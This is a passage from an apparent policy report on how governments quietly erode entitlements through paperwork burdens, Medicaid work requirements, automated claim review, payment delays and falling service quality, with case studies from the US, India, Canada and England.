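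The lawyers also won a 37 percent increase in the grant, spread over two years. Within months the county began requiring recipients to send in a form every month and set up a computer system to cut people off within a day of a missed appointment or form. The county expected another system, which ended payments automatically, to save nearly $10 million. It also expected 75 to 80 percent of the people cut off to reapply at once, which means much of the saving would have come from payments they missed while off the rolls. Blasi opposed the county in this litigation and had reason to choose damaging facts, but the hotel vacancies and the county's own estimates are hard to explain innocently.

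Moynihan and colleagues point out that many administrative burdens serve legitimate purposes, such as keeping out people who don't qualify, but they also argue that politicians choose how heavy to make them. They found that the burden of claiming Medicaid in Wisconsin changed under three successive governors in line with each governor's political philosophy. Changes to a form look technical, so most policymakers may not notice how they affect enrollment.

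### Closed offices and an offer of help

To show that the difficulty of claiming keeps eligible people out, researchers need a case in which claiming became harder or easier while the entitlement stayed the same. The Social Security Administration created one when it closed some of the field offices where staff help people apply for disability benefits. These offices don't make the medical decisions, so closing them didn't change the standard for being disabled.

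Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later, before and after each closing. Applications fell by 10 percent and approvals by 16 percent, and the effect lasted at least two years. People with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions were the most likely to give up.

The gap between the two percentages shows who stopped applying. In an average zip code, the closings led to 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals every three months. If the closings reduced approvals only by putting people off applying, nearly four in five of those people would have been approved, compared with about half of all applicants before the closings. But some of the lost approvals may be for people who still applied, with less help and weaker evidence.

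The hassle that deterred applicants was modest. Average waits at neighboring offices rose by less than five minutes and processing times by about three and a half days, and the nearest open office was ten minutes farther away by car. Deshpande and Li attributed 54 percent of the fall in applications to congestion at the remaining offices, only 4 percent to driving distance, and the rest to other burdens of switching offices. They calculated that applicants would have had to value their time at about $100 an hour to justify giving up. Few people applying for disability benefits could earn that, so either a small hassle deters people far more than the lost time would justify, or applicants faced trouble that the office statistics did not capture.

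Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested the opposite change, making a claim easier. They randomly divided about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania into three equal groups. All were aged 60 or over and on Medicaid, and therefore probably eligible for food stamps, but were not receiving them. The first group received nothing new. The second received a letter and a reminder postcard with a state telephone number to call. The third received the same mailings with the number of a charity whose staff would fill in the application and help collect the documents.

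After nine months, 6 percent of people who received neither a letter nor help had food stamps, compared with 11 percent of those sent a letter and 18 percent of those sent a letter and offered help. The letter alone cost about $20 for each extra person enrolled, and the letter with help cost about $60. Both amounts are small compared with the average benefit for older recipients, about $1,500 a year. Even so, about 70 percent of the people contacted never called, and more than four in five of those offered help still had no food stamps.

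### Medicaid and the proof of work

In June 2018, Arkansas became the first state to require some adults on Medicaid to work. People aged 30 to 49 had to work twenty hours a week, take part in an approved activity such as job training, or qualify for an exemption, and they had to report this online every month. By early 2019 the state had removed 18,000 people from Medicaid, most of whom had never submitted a report. A federal judge stopped the policy later that year.

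*Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (Sommers, Chen and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 8,661 low-income adults by telephone in Arkansas and three other southern states before, during and after the state's work requirement. It compared the change in coverage among Arkansans in the affected age group with the change among younger and older Arkansans, then subtracted the same difference in the other states. By this measure, while the requirement was in force, coverage through Medicaid (including private plans that Arkansas bought with Medicaid money) fell by 13.2 percentage points and the share with no insurance rose by 7.1 points. After a court order halted the requirement, neither figure differed significantly from its earlier level, and employment had not increased.

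More than 95 percent of the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt. If fewer than 5 percent were breaking the rule, most of the people who lost coverage when it fell by 13 points must still have been entitled to it. At the end of 2019, more than 70 percent of Arkansans surveyed were unsure whether the policy was in effect.

Only 15 percent of the people called answered the survey, and they reported their own work and insurance. *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025) used a national survey, which also relied on what people reported about their insurance. It found that the uninsured share rose by 4.4 percentage points, and by 7.4 points among people below the poverty line. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but both analyses found that people lost insurance, and neither found a significant change in employment.

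Far more people lost Medicaid at renewal after the pandemic. From 2020, Congress gave states extra Medicaid money on condition that they kept everyone enrolled. States could start removing people again in April 2023, and they reviewed nearly everyone enrolled. KFF, a health policy research organization, counted more than 25 million removals by the autumn of 2024. About 69 percent were procedural, meaning the state removed people for an incomplete renewal, perhaps because the form went to an old address, without finding them ineligible.

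People removed for procedural reasons weren't necessarily still eligible, since some may have ignored the form after finding a job with insurance. In 2022 the federal health department predicted that about 15 million people would lose coverage and that 6.8 million of them would still qualify. When KFF surveyed adults who had lost coverage, 47 percent were back on Medicaid and 23 percent had no insurance. About thirty states had mistakenly run automatic renewals for whole households instead of for each person, so children who clearly qualified lost coverage when the state couldn't confirm a parent's eligibility. States restored coverage to about half a million people after federal officials found the mistake.

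In July 2025 Congress made the work requirement national. By January 1, 2027, 43 states must apply it to adults covered by the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid or by similar programs, according to KFF's *CMS Requires More Restrictive Definition of Medical Frailty* (2026). The requirement is 80 hours a month, according to Goodwin's *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Issues Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicaid, did not issue the detailed rule until June 1, 2026, which gave states seven months to build their systems. The law will also make these adults renew their coverage every six months instead of every year.

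Nebraska began its Medicaid work requirement early, on May 1, with an index of nearly 300 pages of medical codes to identify people too sick to work (Holland & Knight, 2026). A state can use such an index to exempt people based on its own billing records, without asking them to fill out a form, but a sick person who hasn't seen a doctor has no code in those records. CMS has also narrowed the exemption to illnesses that "significantly" impair a person's ability to meet the requirement, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). A group of states has sued over the rule, and a court has eased the burden of proof for the exemption, according to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law Medicaid Work Requirements*.

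CMS projects that the rule will reduce enrollment by 2.3 million people in the 2027 fiscal year and by more than 3 million in later years, while the Congressional Budget Office expects no meaningful increase in employment. Because the government published that total, much of the loss counts as open under the test for soft revocation. The loss is still soft for people who work the required 80 hours but can't prove it, unless the government also said how many of them it expected to drop. Federal law requires states to check the data they already hold before asking anyone for proof, so the results may be better than in Arkansas.

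### Do hassles screen out people who need less?

In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that making people go through an "ordeal" to claim a benefit, such as a long queue, can direct help to those who need it most. Suppose a benefit is worth $100 and claiming it takes five hours in a queue. Someone who earns $10 an hour loses $50 worth of time and still claims, while someone who earns $30 an hour would lose $150 worth and stays away. The government spends less on people who could manage without the benefit and can give more to the others.

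The result depends on the type of ordeal. Suppose applicants have to fill in a complicated form instead of queuing. The $30 earner finishes it in an hour, at a cost of $30, while the $10 earner needs twelve hours, at a cost of $120. The better-paid person claims and the lower-paid person doesn't. Deshpande and Li show that the original model gives this opposite result if the burden is mental effort rather than time.

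Deshpande and Li's evidence goes against the ordeals argument, since the closings discouraged people who would have qualified more than people who wouldn't. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's evidence supports it. The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled without either, so the existing hassle had been keeping out less needy people. Deshpande and Li also cite a field experiment in Indonesia in which making households apply in person for a welfare program, instead of enrolling them automatically as usual, screened out richer ones.

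These findings are compatible because the studies examined different changes affecting different people. A letter with a telephone number reaches people who open their mail and call, and the 70 percent who didn't call looked needier than those who did. Losing a local office hurts people who were trying to apply but could not manage the forms alone. In Arkansas, nearly everyone met the requirement, so there were almost no ineligible people for the ordeal to screen out.

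Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found signs that people underestimate the benefits they would get, and that needier people underestimate them more. The ordeals argument depends on people correctly weighing the benefit against the trouble of claiming it. If poor people don't claim $1,500 a year because they expect only $200, that doesn't show they can do without the money.

Whether friction is worthwhile also depends on whom one wants to help. Deshpande and Li estimated that the office closings cost society 5.4 times what they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion, when judged by the government's standard of disability. But if only the most severely disabled applicants deserve support, the closings produced a net gain.

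An entitlement's conditions, however, already set out who deserves support. A legislature that wants to help only the most severely disabled can say so in the law. If it leaves the conditions unchanged and uses queues to limit who gets support, people who meet every condition lose support they are owed. Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument also assumes that the government wants to help the poor as much as it can with the money it spends. But Los Angeles County kept hotel rooms empty to save money, and no poorer applicant got a larger grant as a result.

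### When software reviews the claim

Paperwork requirements have always made work for the organizations that impose them too, because somebody has to read the forms and write the refusals. Software reduces the work of refusing. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out tests that didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed off on the rejections in batches. Cigna answered that the system sped up payment for routine claims and did not deny anyone care, because the company reviewed the claims after treatment.

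In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Traditional Medicare, the part the government runs directly, had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In the pilot, private technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. If a doctor doesn't ask for approval in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays. Only a licensed clinician, not the software, can refuse a request.

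CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. If the share is 15 percent and a doctor asks to implant a $20,000 device, the company earns $3,000 if it refuses and the refusal holds, and nothing if it approves. The clinician and the quality measures may outweigh that incentive in a clear case, but they are a much weaker check in a borderline case, where a refusal would be easy to defend. The company can refuse such requests without breaking a rule, and Medicare's list of covered treatments stays the same.

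Patients can appeal when an insurer refuses to approve care, but few do. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for approval in 2023, by KFF's count. Patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12 percent of those refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed more than 80 percent of the refusals that were appealed. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the other refusals would have been reversed less often. But if even a quarter of them were wrong, that would be about 700,000 wrong refusals in a year.

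These figures include decisions made with and without automation. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. The timing is consistent with automation contributing to the rise, but it doesn't show how many of the extra refusals the software caused or how many were mistaken. Some states also use algorithms to set the hours of home care a person receives, which reduces the service for people already enrolled.

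### When claimants have software too

AI chatbots can also make claiming easier by explaining the rules in plain language, drafting appeals and filling in much of a form. If enough people use them, a government that budgeted for 60 percent of eligible people to claim may have to pay 80 percent.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for signs of such surges in twelve countries. They define flooding as AI agents, including ordinary chatbots, increasing the number or complexity of requests enough to strain a service. They used language models to find and check candidate cases, which people then verified. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met their criteria, which required a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change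 to AI.

In 87 percent of the 84 cases, people used AI to generate text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Submissions were longer or more complicated in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, and 42 cases involved both. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long. In Brazil, people applied for disability benefits with medical certificates forged with AI. Most users, however, appeared to be acting in good faith. Only nine of the cases concerned benefits and social protection, so there is little evidence on the programs most relevant to this report.

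Schmitz and colleagues say their method cannot show how common flooding is or whether AI caused any particular surge. They collected only positive cases, so they can't tell what share of services have seen no change. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and in some the increase began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They included a case only if somebody had blamed AI. This rule probably excludes cases in which nobody noticed AI use, since an official can spot a rambling AI-written letter but not a short form that AI filled in correctly. It could also let in cases where an official blamed AI for a backlog that had other causes.

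Longer letters don't necessarily get more people paid. In the German cases, Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants were more likely to win. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let ten food-stamp applicants, each refused at least once, try a chatbot loaded with a state's policy manual. Some expected to feel less judged by it than by a caseworker, but the chatbot also brought new burdens, and users risked trusting it more than it deserved. Nine of the ten had at least a bachelor's degree, so they may have coped better than most applicants would.

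Governments can answer a surge by hiring staff, redesigning the service, using AI to process claims, cutting the entitlement or adding friction that makes claims harder again. So far their responses have mostly been small. They introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases and added friction in 14. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japan blocked some submissions to a public consultation by IP address. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be tempted by friction because it is the fastest response. Redesigning a service can take years, and cutting the amount or narrowing eligibility usually needs a vote.

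Friction is the most likely form of soft revocation where a government has promised more than it budgeted for. Schmitz and colleagues note that the British Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on past take-up. Such a budget balances as long as some eligible people don't claim. If AI helps them claim, the government must find more money, cut the benefit openly or find another way to limit the number of people it pays.

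New requirements would fall hardest on people without AI assistants. Fees for welfare applications are illegal in many countries, but a government can still require interviews in person, stricter proof of identity or more documents. A claimant with a good AI assistant can produce ten documents almost as easily as five, while someone without one faces twice the paperwork despite having done nothing to cause the surge. To avoid this, Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems, which could stop repeat submissions and fill in forms with data the government already has. Paying people automatically would go further, since nobody would have to claim.

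## Delay, and who runs the clock

Automatic payment would remove the need to claim, but the money could still come late. An allocator that pays a monthly care budget of 1,000 three months late refuses nobody and does not reduce the amount, but it holds 3,000 of each person's money for as long as the delay lasts. Across 10,000 people, that is an interest-free loan of 30 million to the allocator.

### What waiting costs

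The accounting formula's delay factor of 0.97 for a six-month wait is reasonable for someone with savings. Someone without savings has to borrow, and at 3 percent a month a loan of 1,000 costs 194 in interest over six months, so she keeps only 806 when the money comes. *Administrative failures in anti-poverty programmes and household welfare*, a working paper on India's rural employment scheme, similarly finds in a model of a household's lifetime spending that late wages act as a hidden tax on consumption and lower the household's net worth.

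Interest on a late payment doesn't always make up for the delay. Suppose a tenant has to wait six months for 5,000 in benefits, and her landlord evicts her over unpaid rent in the meantime. By the time the 5,000 arrives with 150 in interest, she has spent 3,000 on moving and a new deposit.

Delays in medical care can be fatal. A study of more than five million patients admitted through English emergency departments found one extra death within a month for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arriving, according to HealthExec. All of these patients were eventually given a bed. The study did not assign waits at random, and waits are longest when hospitals are crowded, so crowding may have caused some of the deaths in other ways.

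Waiting also reduces the number of people still owed payment. If 1 percent of people with good claims die or give up each month, about 89 out of 100 remain after one year and 79 after two. Doubling the wait from one year to two therefore lets the allocator avoid ten payments without refusing anybody. The formula counts these people under the chance of receipt, and including them in the delay factor too would count the loss twice.

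### Disability appeals in the United States

When the US Social Security Administration refuses someone disability benefits, the applicant can ask for a second review by different staff, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then a review by the agency's Appeals Council. The applicant has 60 days to request each step, but the agency has no comparable deadline. In *Heckler v. Day* (1984), the Supreme Court threw out deadlines that a lower court had imposed for disability claims in Vermont, partly because Congress had repeatedly declined to set any.

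In *Social Security Disability* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined about 9 million appeals from fiscal years 2008 to 2019 and matched records of people who appealed with records of deaths and bankruptcies. Among people who appealed, the median wait from the claim to the end of the appeal rose from 561 days for those who claimed in 2010 to 839 days for those who claimed in 2015, mostly because of the queue for a hearing. The Social Security Administration then shortened that queue, cutting its average processing time for hearings from 605 days in 2017 to 506 in 2019. GAO's figures end there, before the pandemic.

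The medians understate how long it takes to pursue an appeal to the end. GAO measures the wait up to the last decision an applicant requested, so a person who gives up early is recorded as having a short wait. About 23 percent of people who lost at the second review did not request a hearing. An agency can therefore lower its median wait by exhausting applicants until they stop appealing.

While waiting for a decision on their appeals, 109,725 people died, about 1.2 percent of those who appealed. GAO did not know the causes of death, and more deaths would be expected among people who report severe illness. In 2017 people waiting for a hearing died at about two and a half times the rate of the general adult population, but at about a quarter of the rate of people the agency had recently approved, so the agency seems to approve many of the sickest applicants early. Still, 49 percent of completed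 appeals ended in an award. If the people who died would have won as often as the others, about 54,000 of them were owed a benefit when they died. Their families can sometimes collect the back payments, but the applicants never had the money to live on.

GAO also found that about 48,000 people went bankrupt while waiting between 2014 and 2019, but it did not try to establish whether the wait was a cause. About 45,000 other applicants had gone bankrupt before they claimed and 90,000 did so after their final decision, so illness and lost work bankrupt many people regardless of the wait. But the Social Security Administration later approved 44.6 percent of those who went bankrupt while waiting, roughly 21,000 people. Applicants also can't easily support themselves by working while they wait. In 2020, most could lose their eligibility if they earned more than $1,260 a month.

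### A place on a waiting list

Courts can treat a long wait as a breach. Quebec's public health plan covered medically necessary care, and the province banned private insurance for anything the plan covered. George Zeliotis, a patient who had campaigned against waiting times, and Jacques Chaoulli, a doctor who wanted to open a private hospital, challenged the ban. In *Chaoulli v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban by four votes to three. The majority accepted evidence that waiting lists for some operations raised patients' risk of death or irreparable injury.

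The case is famous for Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin's statement, quoted in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, that "access to a waiting list is not access to health care." Only three of the seven judges signed the opinion containing that sentence, which found a breach of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The fourth judge in the majority, Marie Deschamps, relied only on Quebec's own charter, so the Court did not establish a national right to timely care.

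The judgment also did nothing directly to shorten the queue. According to CUPE's *Inside the Chaoulli ruling*, a critical account by a public employees' union, the judges noted that the two men had not asked them to order more spending or shorter waits. The men wanted only permission to buy insurance, which is of little use to a patient who can't afford the premiums. The reasoning of McLachlin and her colleagues also depended on the ban. They found a breach because the government had made itself the only practical source of care for most people and then failed to provide it within a reasonable time. That argument would not apply to a government that allowed private insurance, even if its public queue grew just as long.

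In a passage reproduced by PNHP, an American doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, the dissenting judges questioned how anyone would apply the standard, asking what counts as a reasonable time and how short a waiting list must be. The majority gave no number, so a patient who has waited five months for a new hip can't tell from the judgment whether the province has broken the law.

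### India's fifteen days

India's rural employment guarantee, which Parliament passed in 2005, promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Officials had to pay wages within 15 days of closing the muster roll, the attendance record for a spell of work. From January 2014, according to a government reply to Parliament, workers were owed 0.05 percent of their unpaid wages for each day of delay beyond the sixteenth day after the roll closed. That is about 18 percent a year, more than the Indian government pays to borrow, so paying full compensation would have cost it more than borrowing to pay wages on time.

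Payment had two stages. The state government measured the work, entered it in a computer system and issued an electronic transfer order. The central government, which paid the wages, then had seven days to send the money to the worker's account, according to the research group LibTech India (2021). But the official software stopped counting the delay when the state issued its order.

Suppose a worker earned 1,000 rupees, the state issued the payment order on day 15, and the money arrived on day 65. She was paid 50 days late and was owed about 25 rupees in compensation, but the software showed no delay and no compensation.

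Narayanan, Dhorajiwala and Golani compared the dates on more than nine million payments in ten states in the 2016–17 financial year. Only 21 percent arrived on time, and the central government took more than 50 days on average to complete its stage. *Delay in compensation wrongly calculated under NREGA*, Governance Now's report on the researchers' press conference, states that the official system counted only part of the delay in about 47 percent of payments and none of it in another 33 percent. In the official records, a little over half of the payments would therefore have appeared to be on time.

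The error saved the government money. Scroll.in reports that the ministry put the compensation due for the year at 519 crore rupees (5.19 billion), while the researchers calculated 1,208 crore. Local officials could also reject compensation, and Narayanan and colleagues report that only 6 percent of the official amount was paid. If both figures are right, workers got about 31 crore of the 1,208 crore they were owed, less than 3 percent, and the effective penalty was about half a percent a year instead of 18 percent.

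As with Argentina's price index, the party that owed the money controlled the measurement. The researchers could detect the problem because the scheme published its transactions online, including the dates. The ministry accepted their findings and the Supreme Court of India issued orders based on them, but the problem persisted. In a report on the state of Andhra Pradesh, LibTech India (2021) found that the state's system did not calculate delay compensation at all. The same report shows that faster payment was possible, since the central government had processed the state's payments in under seven days the year before, during the pandemic.

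The *Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* Act (2025) replaced the old scheme on July 1, 2026. It raises the guarantee to 125 days a year and requires the states to build a computer system that calculates compensation automatically, from the day the muster roll closes to the day the wages reach the worker's account. The system must also display the days of delay, the compensation due and the amount paid. If the compensation itself is more than 15 days late, it earns compensation too.

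This wording covers the central government's stage, but the old law also entitled workers to compensation until they were paid, and the software ignored it. The new Act has weaknesses of its own:

- It has two starting points. One section requires payment within a fortnight of the work, while the compensation rule counts from the closing of the muster roll. If officials close the roll two weeks late, the worker loses two weeks of compensation.
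- The states pay the compensation, whoever caused the delay. They may recover it from the officials or agencies responsible, but the Act's examples of stages to time end when the state uploads its transfer order, exactly where the old clock stopped.
- A state must verify the compensation before paying it, which gives officials another chance to say no.

The Act also changes who gains from delay. The central government used to pay all the wages for unskilled work. Now most states pay 40 percent, and all spending above an allocation that the central government sets. The guarantee's second deadline is for providing work. If a household gets none within 15 days of applying, the state owes it an unemployment allowance of at least a quarter of the wage for the first thirty days and at least half after that.

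At a wage of 300 rupees, a day of work costs the state 120 rupees plus its share of materials. If the state provides no work, it owes an allowance that can be as little as 75 rupees a day for the first thirty days and never has to exceed 150. Once the state has used up its allocation, a day of work costs it the full 300. At those minimum allowance rates, missing the deadline for providing work is often cheaper than meeting it. The states have until the end of 2026 to write their own schemes under the Act, so it is too early to judge how they will behave.

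### England's four hours

In the early 2000s the English health service required hospitals to see, treat, and either admit or discharge emergency patients within four hours. Patients received no compensation when a hospital missed the deadline, but the government published a rating for each hospital, and managers whose hospitals did badly could lose their jobs. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent between April and June 2004.

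Those figures came from the hospitals the government was rating. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood 2006) compares them with patient surveys. Officially, 96 percent of patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had been. Patients may misremember or count from a different moment. Nobody had systematically audited the hospitals' data, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real.

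Researchers found several ways in which hospitals met the four-hour emergency target without serving patients better. Some brought in extra staff or cancelled planned operations during the weeks when the government measured waits. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of arriving inside, which kept the ambulances from other emergencies. Under a separate target, patients had to be in a hospital bed within twelve hours of emergency admission, and some hospitals complied by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

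Other deadlines produced similar results. Ambulance crews had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and investigators found signs in a third of ambulance services that staff had altered times to meet the target. The share of calls that a service classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

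There is nevertheless good evidence that the four-hour target shortened waits and saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, compared the bunching of waiting times just below four hours with the pattern expected without a target. They estimated that the target cut affected patients' time in the emergency department by 21 minutes and their mortality by 14 percent. Altered records could explain the shorter waits but are unlikely to explain the fall in deaths.

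The target also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them, so faster care was not the only possible reason deaths fell. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, describes how the researchers separated the two explanations by comparing patients with different diagnoses and periods when hospitals were more or less full. Deaths fell most where waits fell most, and showed no relationship to extra admissions. The target was still worth having, at least for the patients it covered, even though hospitals partly cheated on it.

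England's four-hour target for emergency departments lost force while it was still in place. Among patients admitted to hospital from emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018, the average wait was just under five hours and about 38 percent waited longer than the target allowed, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*. A patient who waited seven hours could not claim any payment.

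### Writing a deadline

An enforceable deadline specifies the events that start and stop the clock, who records them, and a penalty that applies automatically.

The claimant should be able to start the clock and prove when it started, for example by filing an application and getting a dated receipt. The clock should not start when a muster roll is closed or a patient is let in from an ambulance, because the allocator decides when those things happen. It should stop when the claimant has the money or the treatment. If it stops when one office passes the file to another, the delay can move to the next office, as it did in India.

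It also matters who records the times. Banks record deposits and ambulance services record their arrivals at hospitals, and neither is bound by the deadline being measured. But the ambulance crews' altered response times show that such records are reliable only if the people keeping them have no target of their own. Publishing individual transactions, without names, lets outsiders check the dates.

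A penalty has to cost the allocator more than the delay saves. Suppose that the allocator borrows at a yearly rate r and that a share d of claimants die or give up during a year's wait, so that it never pays them. It breaks even on the delay if the yearly penalty, paid to the claimants who remain, is

> (1 + r) ÷ (1 − d) − 1

If r is 4 percent, the penalty must exceed 4 percent when nobody drops out, 15.6 percent when 10 percent drop out, and 30 percent when 20 percent do. Interest at the market rate is therefore too little wherever waiting drives people away. India's 18 percent would have been enough with 10 percent dropping out, if workers had received it. The penalty should also fall on whichever body caused the delay, since a state government that pays for the central government's delays can do little to prevent them. Some health systems let patients go to another provider after a missed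 deadline, which helps people who need treatment more than they need money.

A large penalty for delay gives an agency a new reason to refuse claims, because a refusal also stops the clock. A disability office with 120 days to decide can refuse every difficult claim on day 119. The rule can remove that advantage by running the penalty from the date of the original claim if an appeal succeeds. In the half of American disability appeals that end in an award, the agency would then owe interest on the entire wait, including the time taken by the appeal. No such rule helps a patient whom a hurried doctor sends home in three hours with the wrong diagnosis, because the hospital has met the deadline.

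## Falling quality in guaranteed services

Deadlines and price indexes work because people can count days and dollars. It is much harder to write a rule about how carefully a doctor examines a patient or how patiently a carer helps someone out of bed. Economists call such features non-contractible quality. Users care about them, and everyone involved can often see them, but nobody can describe them well enough for a court to enforce them. An allocator that owes a service instead of money can therefore spend less on these features without breaking its promise. The amount, take-up and waiting time stay the same, and only the quality factor in the accounting formula falls.

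### Why a contractor cuts too far

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private company. Their main example was a prison. The government agrees on a price P for a basic service that is worth B₀ to society and costs the manager C₀ to provide. The manager can then put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality, with both efforts measured in money:

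> benefit to society = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)
>
> manager's running cost = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the saving from cost cutting, b(e) is the harm it does to quality, and β(i) is the gain from improvements, net of their cost. Neither kind of effort breaches the contract, which is too vague to rule either out. The government can see what the manager has done but can't prove it to a court.

If the two sides could contract on everything, they would choose e and i to make c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i as large as possible. The conditions for this are

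> c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

where the prime marks the effect of one more dollar of effort. The last dollar spent on cutting costs should bring in a dollar of savings after subtracting the harm to quality.

A private contractor controls the prison and can make any change the contract doesn't forbid, so it keeps all the savings. To get paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two split the gain equally. The contractor's payoff is

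> P − C₀ + c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

and it chooses

> c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The contractor ignores the harm b(e) because the government and the prisoners bear all of it. Each further dollar of effort to cut costs saves less than the one before, so without counting the harm, the contractor keeps cutting past the point where society would want it to stop. It also improves quality too little, because it gets only half the gain.

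A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change. The government can also replace the manager and still use some of his ideas. If λ is the share of their value that it would lose without him, he can bargain for half of that share:

> P − C₀ + (λ ÷ 2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

His conditions are

> (λ ÷ 2) × [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ ÷ 2) × β′(i) = 1

The employee takes the harm into account, but because he gets at most half of any gain, he does too little of everything. The alternative is a contractor who cuts too much.

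The total gain or loss to society can depend heavily on how much cost savings harm quality. As a made-up example, let c(e) = 20√e, β(i) = 8√i and λ = ½, and suppose that every dollar saved does a fixed amount of damage to quality. The table gives the results compared with the basic service.

| Damage per dollar saved | Best possible | Contractor | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 97 | 92 | 42 |
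| $0.80 | 20 | −48 | 9 |

In the second row, the contractor profits by spending 100 on effort to save 200, but does 160 of damage. With these functions, hiring a contractor is better as long as saving a dollar does less than about 46 cents of damage.

Hart and colleagues argue that a contractor does better than public provision in two situations. In the first, cost cutting does little harm to quality, as with garbage collection. In the second, there is little to cut and government employees have weak incentives to improve anything. Public provision is better when the harm to quality nearly cancels the savings and either improvements don't matter much or public managers are hard to replace. In their model, a contractor always has lower costs than a public provider, but its quality can be higher or lower.

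The model assumes a government that wants good quality and is prepared to refuse harmful cuts. If a government wants to erode an entitlement, public ownership protects nobody, because the official who could veto the cut is the one asking for it. Hart and colleagues consider other kinds of self-interested politicians. A corrupt one privatizes too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a contract than a warden will pay for a job, and one who owes favors to public sector unions privatizes too little.

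*Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (Hart, 2003) extends the argument to governments that pay one firm to both build and run a facility. A firm that will run the prison it builds has a reason to build it well, but also a reason to install an electric fence that replaces guards, even if the government did not intend this. Hart concludes that such contracts suit services whose quality is easier to specify than the quality of the building. He tentatively suggests that hospitals might qualify and that prisons and schools probably don't.

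### One meal a day

Suppose a city owes every housebound resident one food delivery a day containing at least 2,000 calories. At first, the contractor spends $11 a day on meals worth $14 to the resident. The terms cover only calories and deliveries, so the contractor can save money on every other feature.

| Change | Contractor saves per day | Resident loses per day |
|---|---|---|
| Starch and oil instead of fresh fruit and vegetables | $1.80 | $2.50 |
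| Cheaper protein | $1.20 | $1.00 |
| Cold food to reheat instead of hot food | $0.90 | $1.20 |
| One menu for everybody | $0.60 | $0.80 |
| Delivery at any time from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Driver leaves the box at the door without knocking | $0.70 | $1.40 |
| All six | $6.20 | $8.40 |

The contractor makes all six changes. It now spends $4.80 a day on food worth $5.60 to the resident, so the quality factor has fallen to 0.40. The resident still gets 2,000 calories and one delivery every day, so an inspector checking the service against the terms would find no violation.

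Only the cheaper protein saves more than the resident loses, so an official who cared about both the budget and the resident would approve only that change. The other five do more harm than they save. Hart and colleagues assume for simplicity that a cut never does this, but they mention untrained prison guards as a possible exception.

Competitive bidding can make matters worse. A firm that means to keep the fresh vegetables and hot food has to bid at least $11, while one that plans to make every cut can bid $5. The city cannot tell from the terms that it is buying something different. Taxpayers, rather than the contractor, then get most of the savings, but the resident's meals are just as bad.

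If the city adds a requirement that the food arrive hot, the resident gets back $1.20 a day and the contractor loses $0.90, but the other five cuts remain. Each further requirement would help, even if the list can never be complete. If the city paid the $11 in cash instead, a resident who could shop or order in could at least choose which features to give up.

### Private prisons

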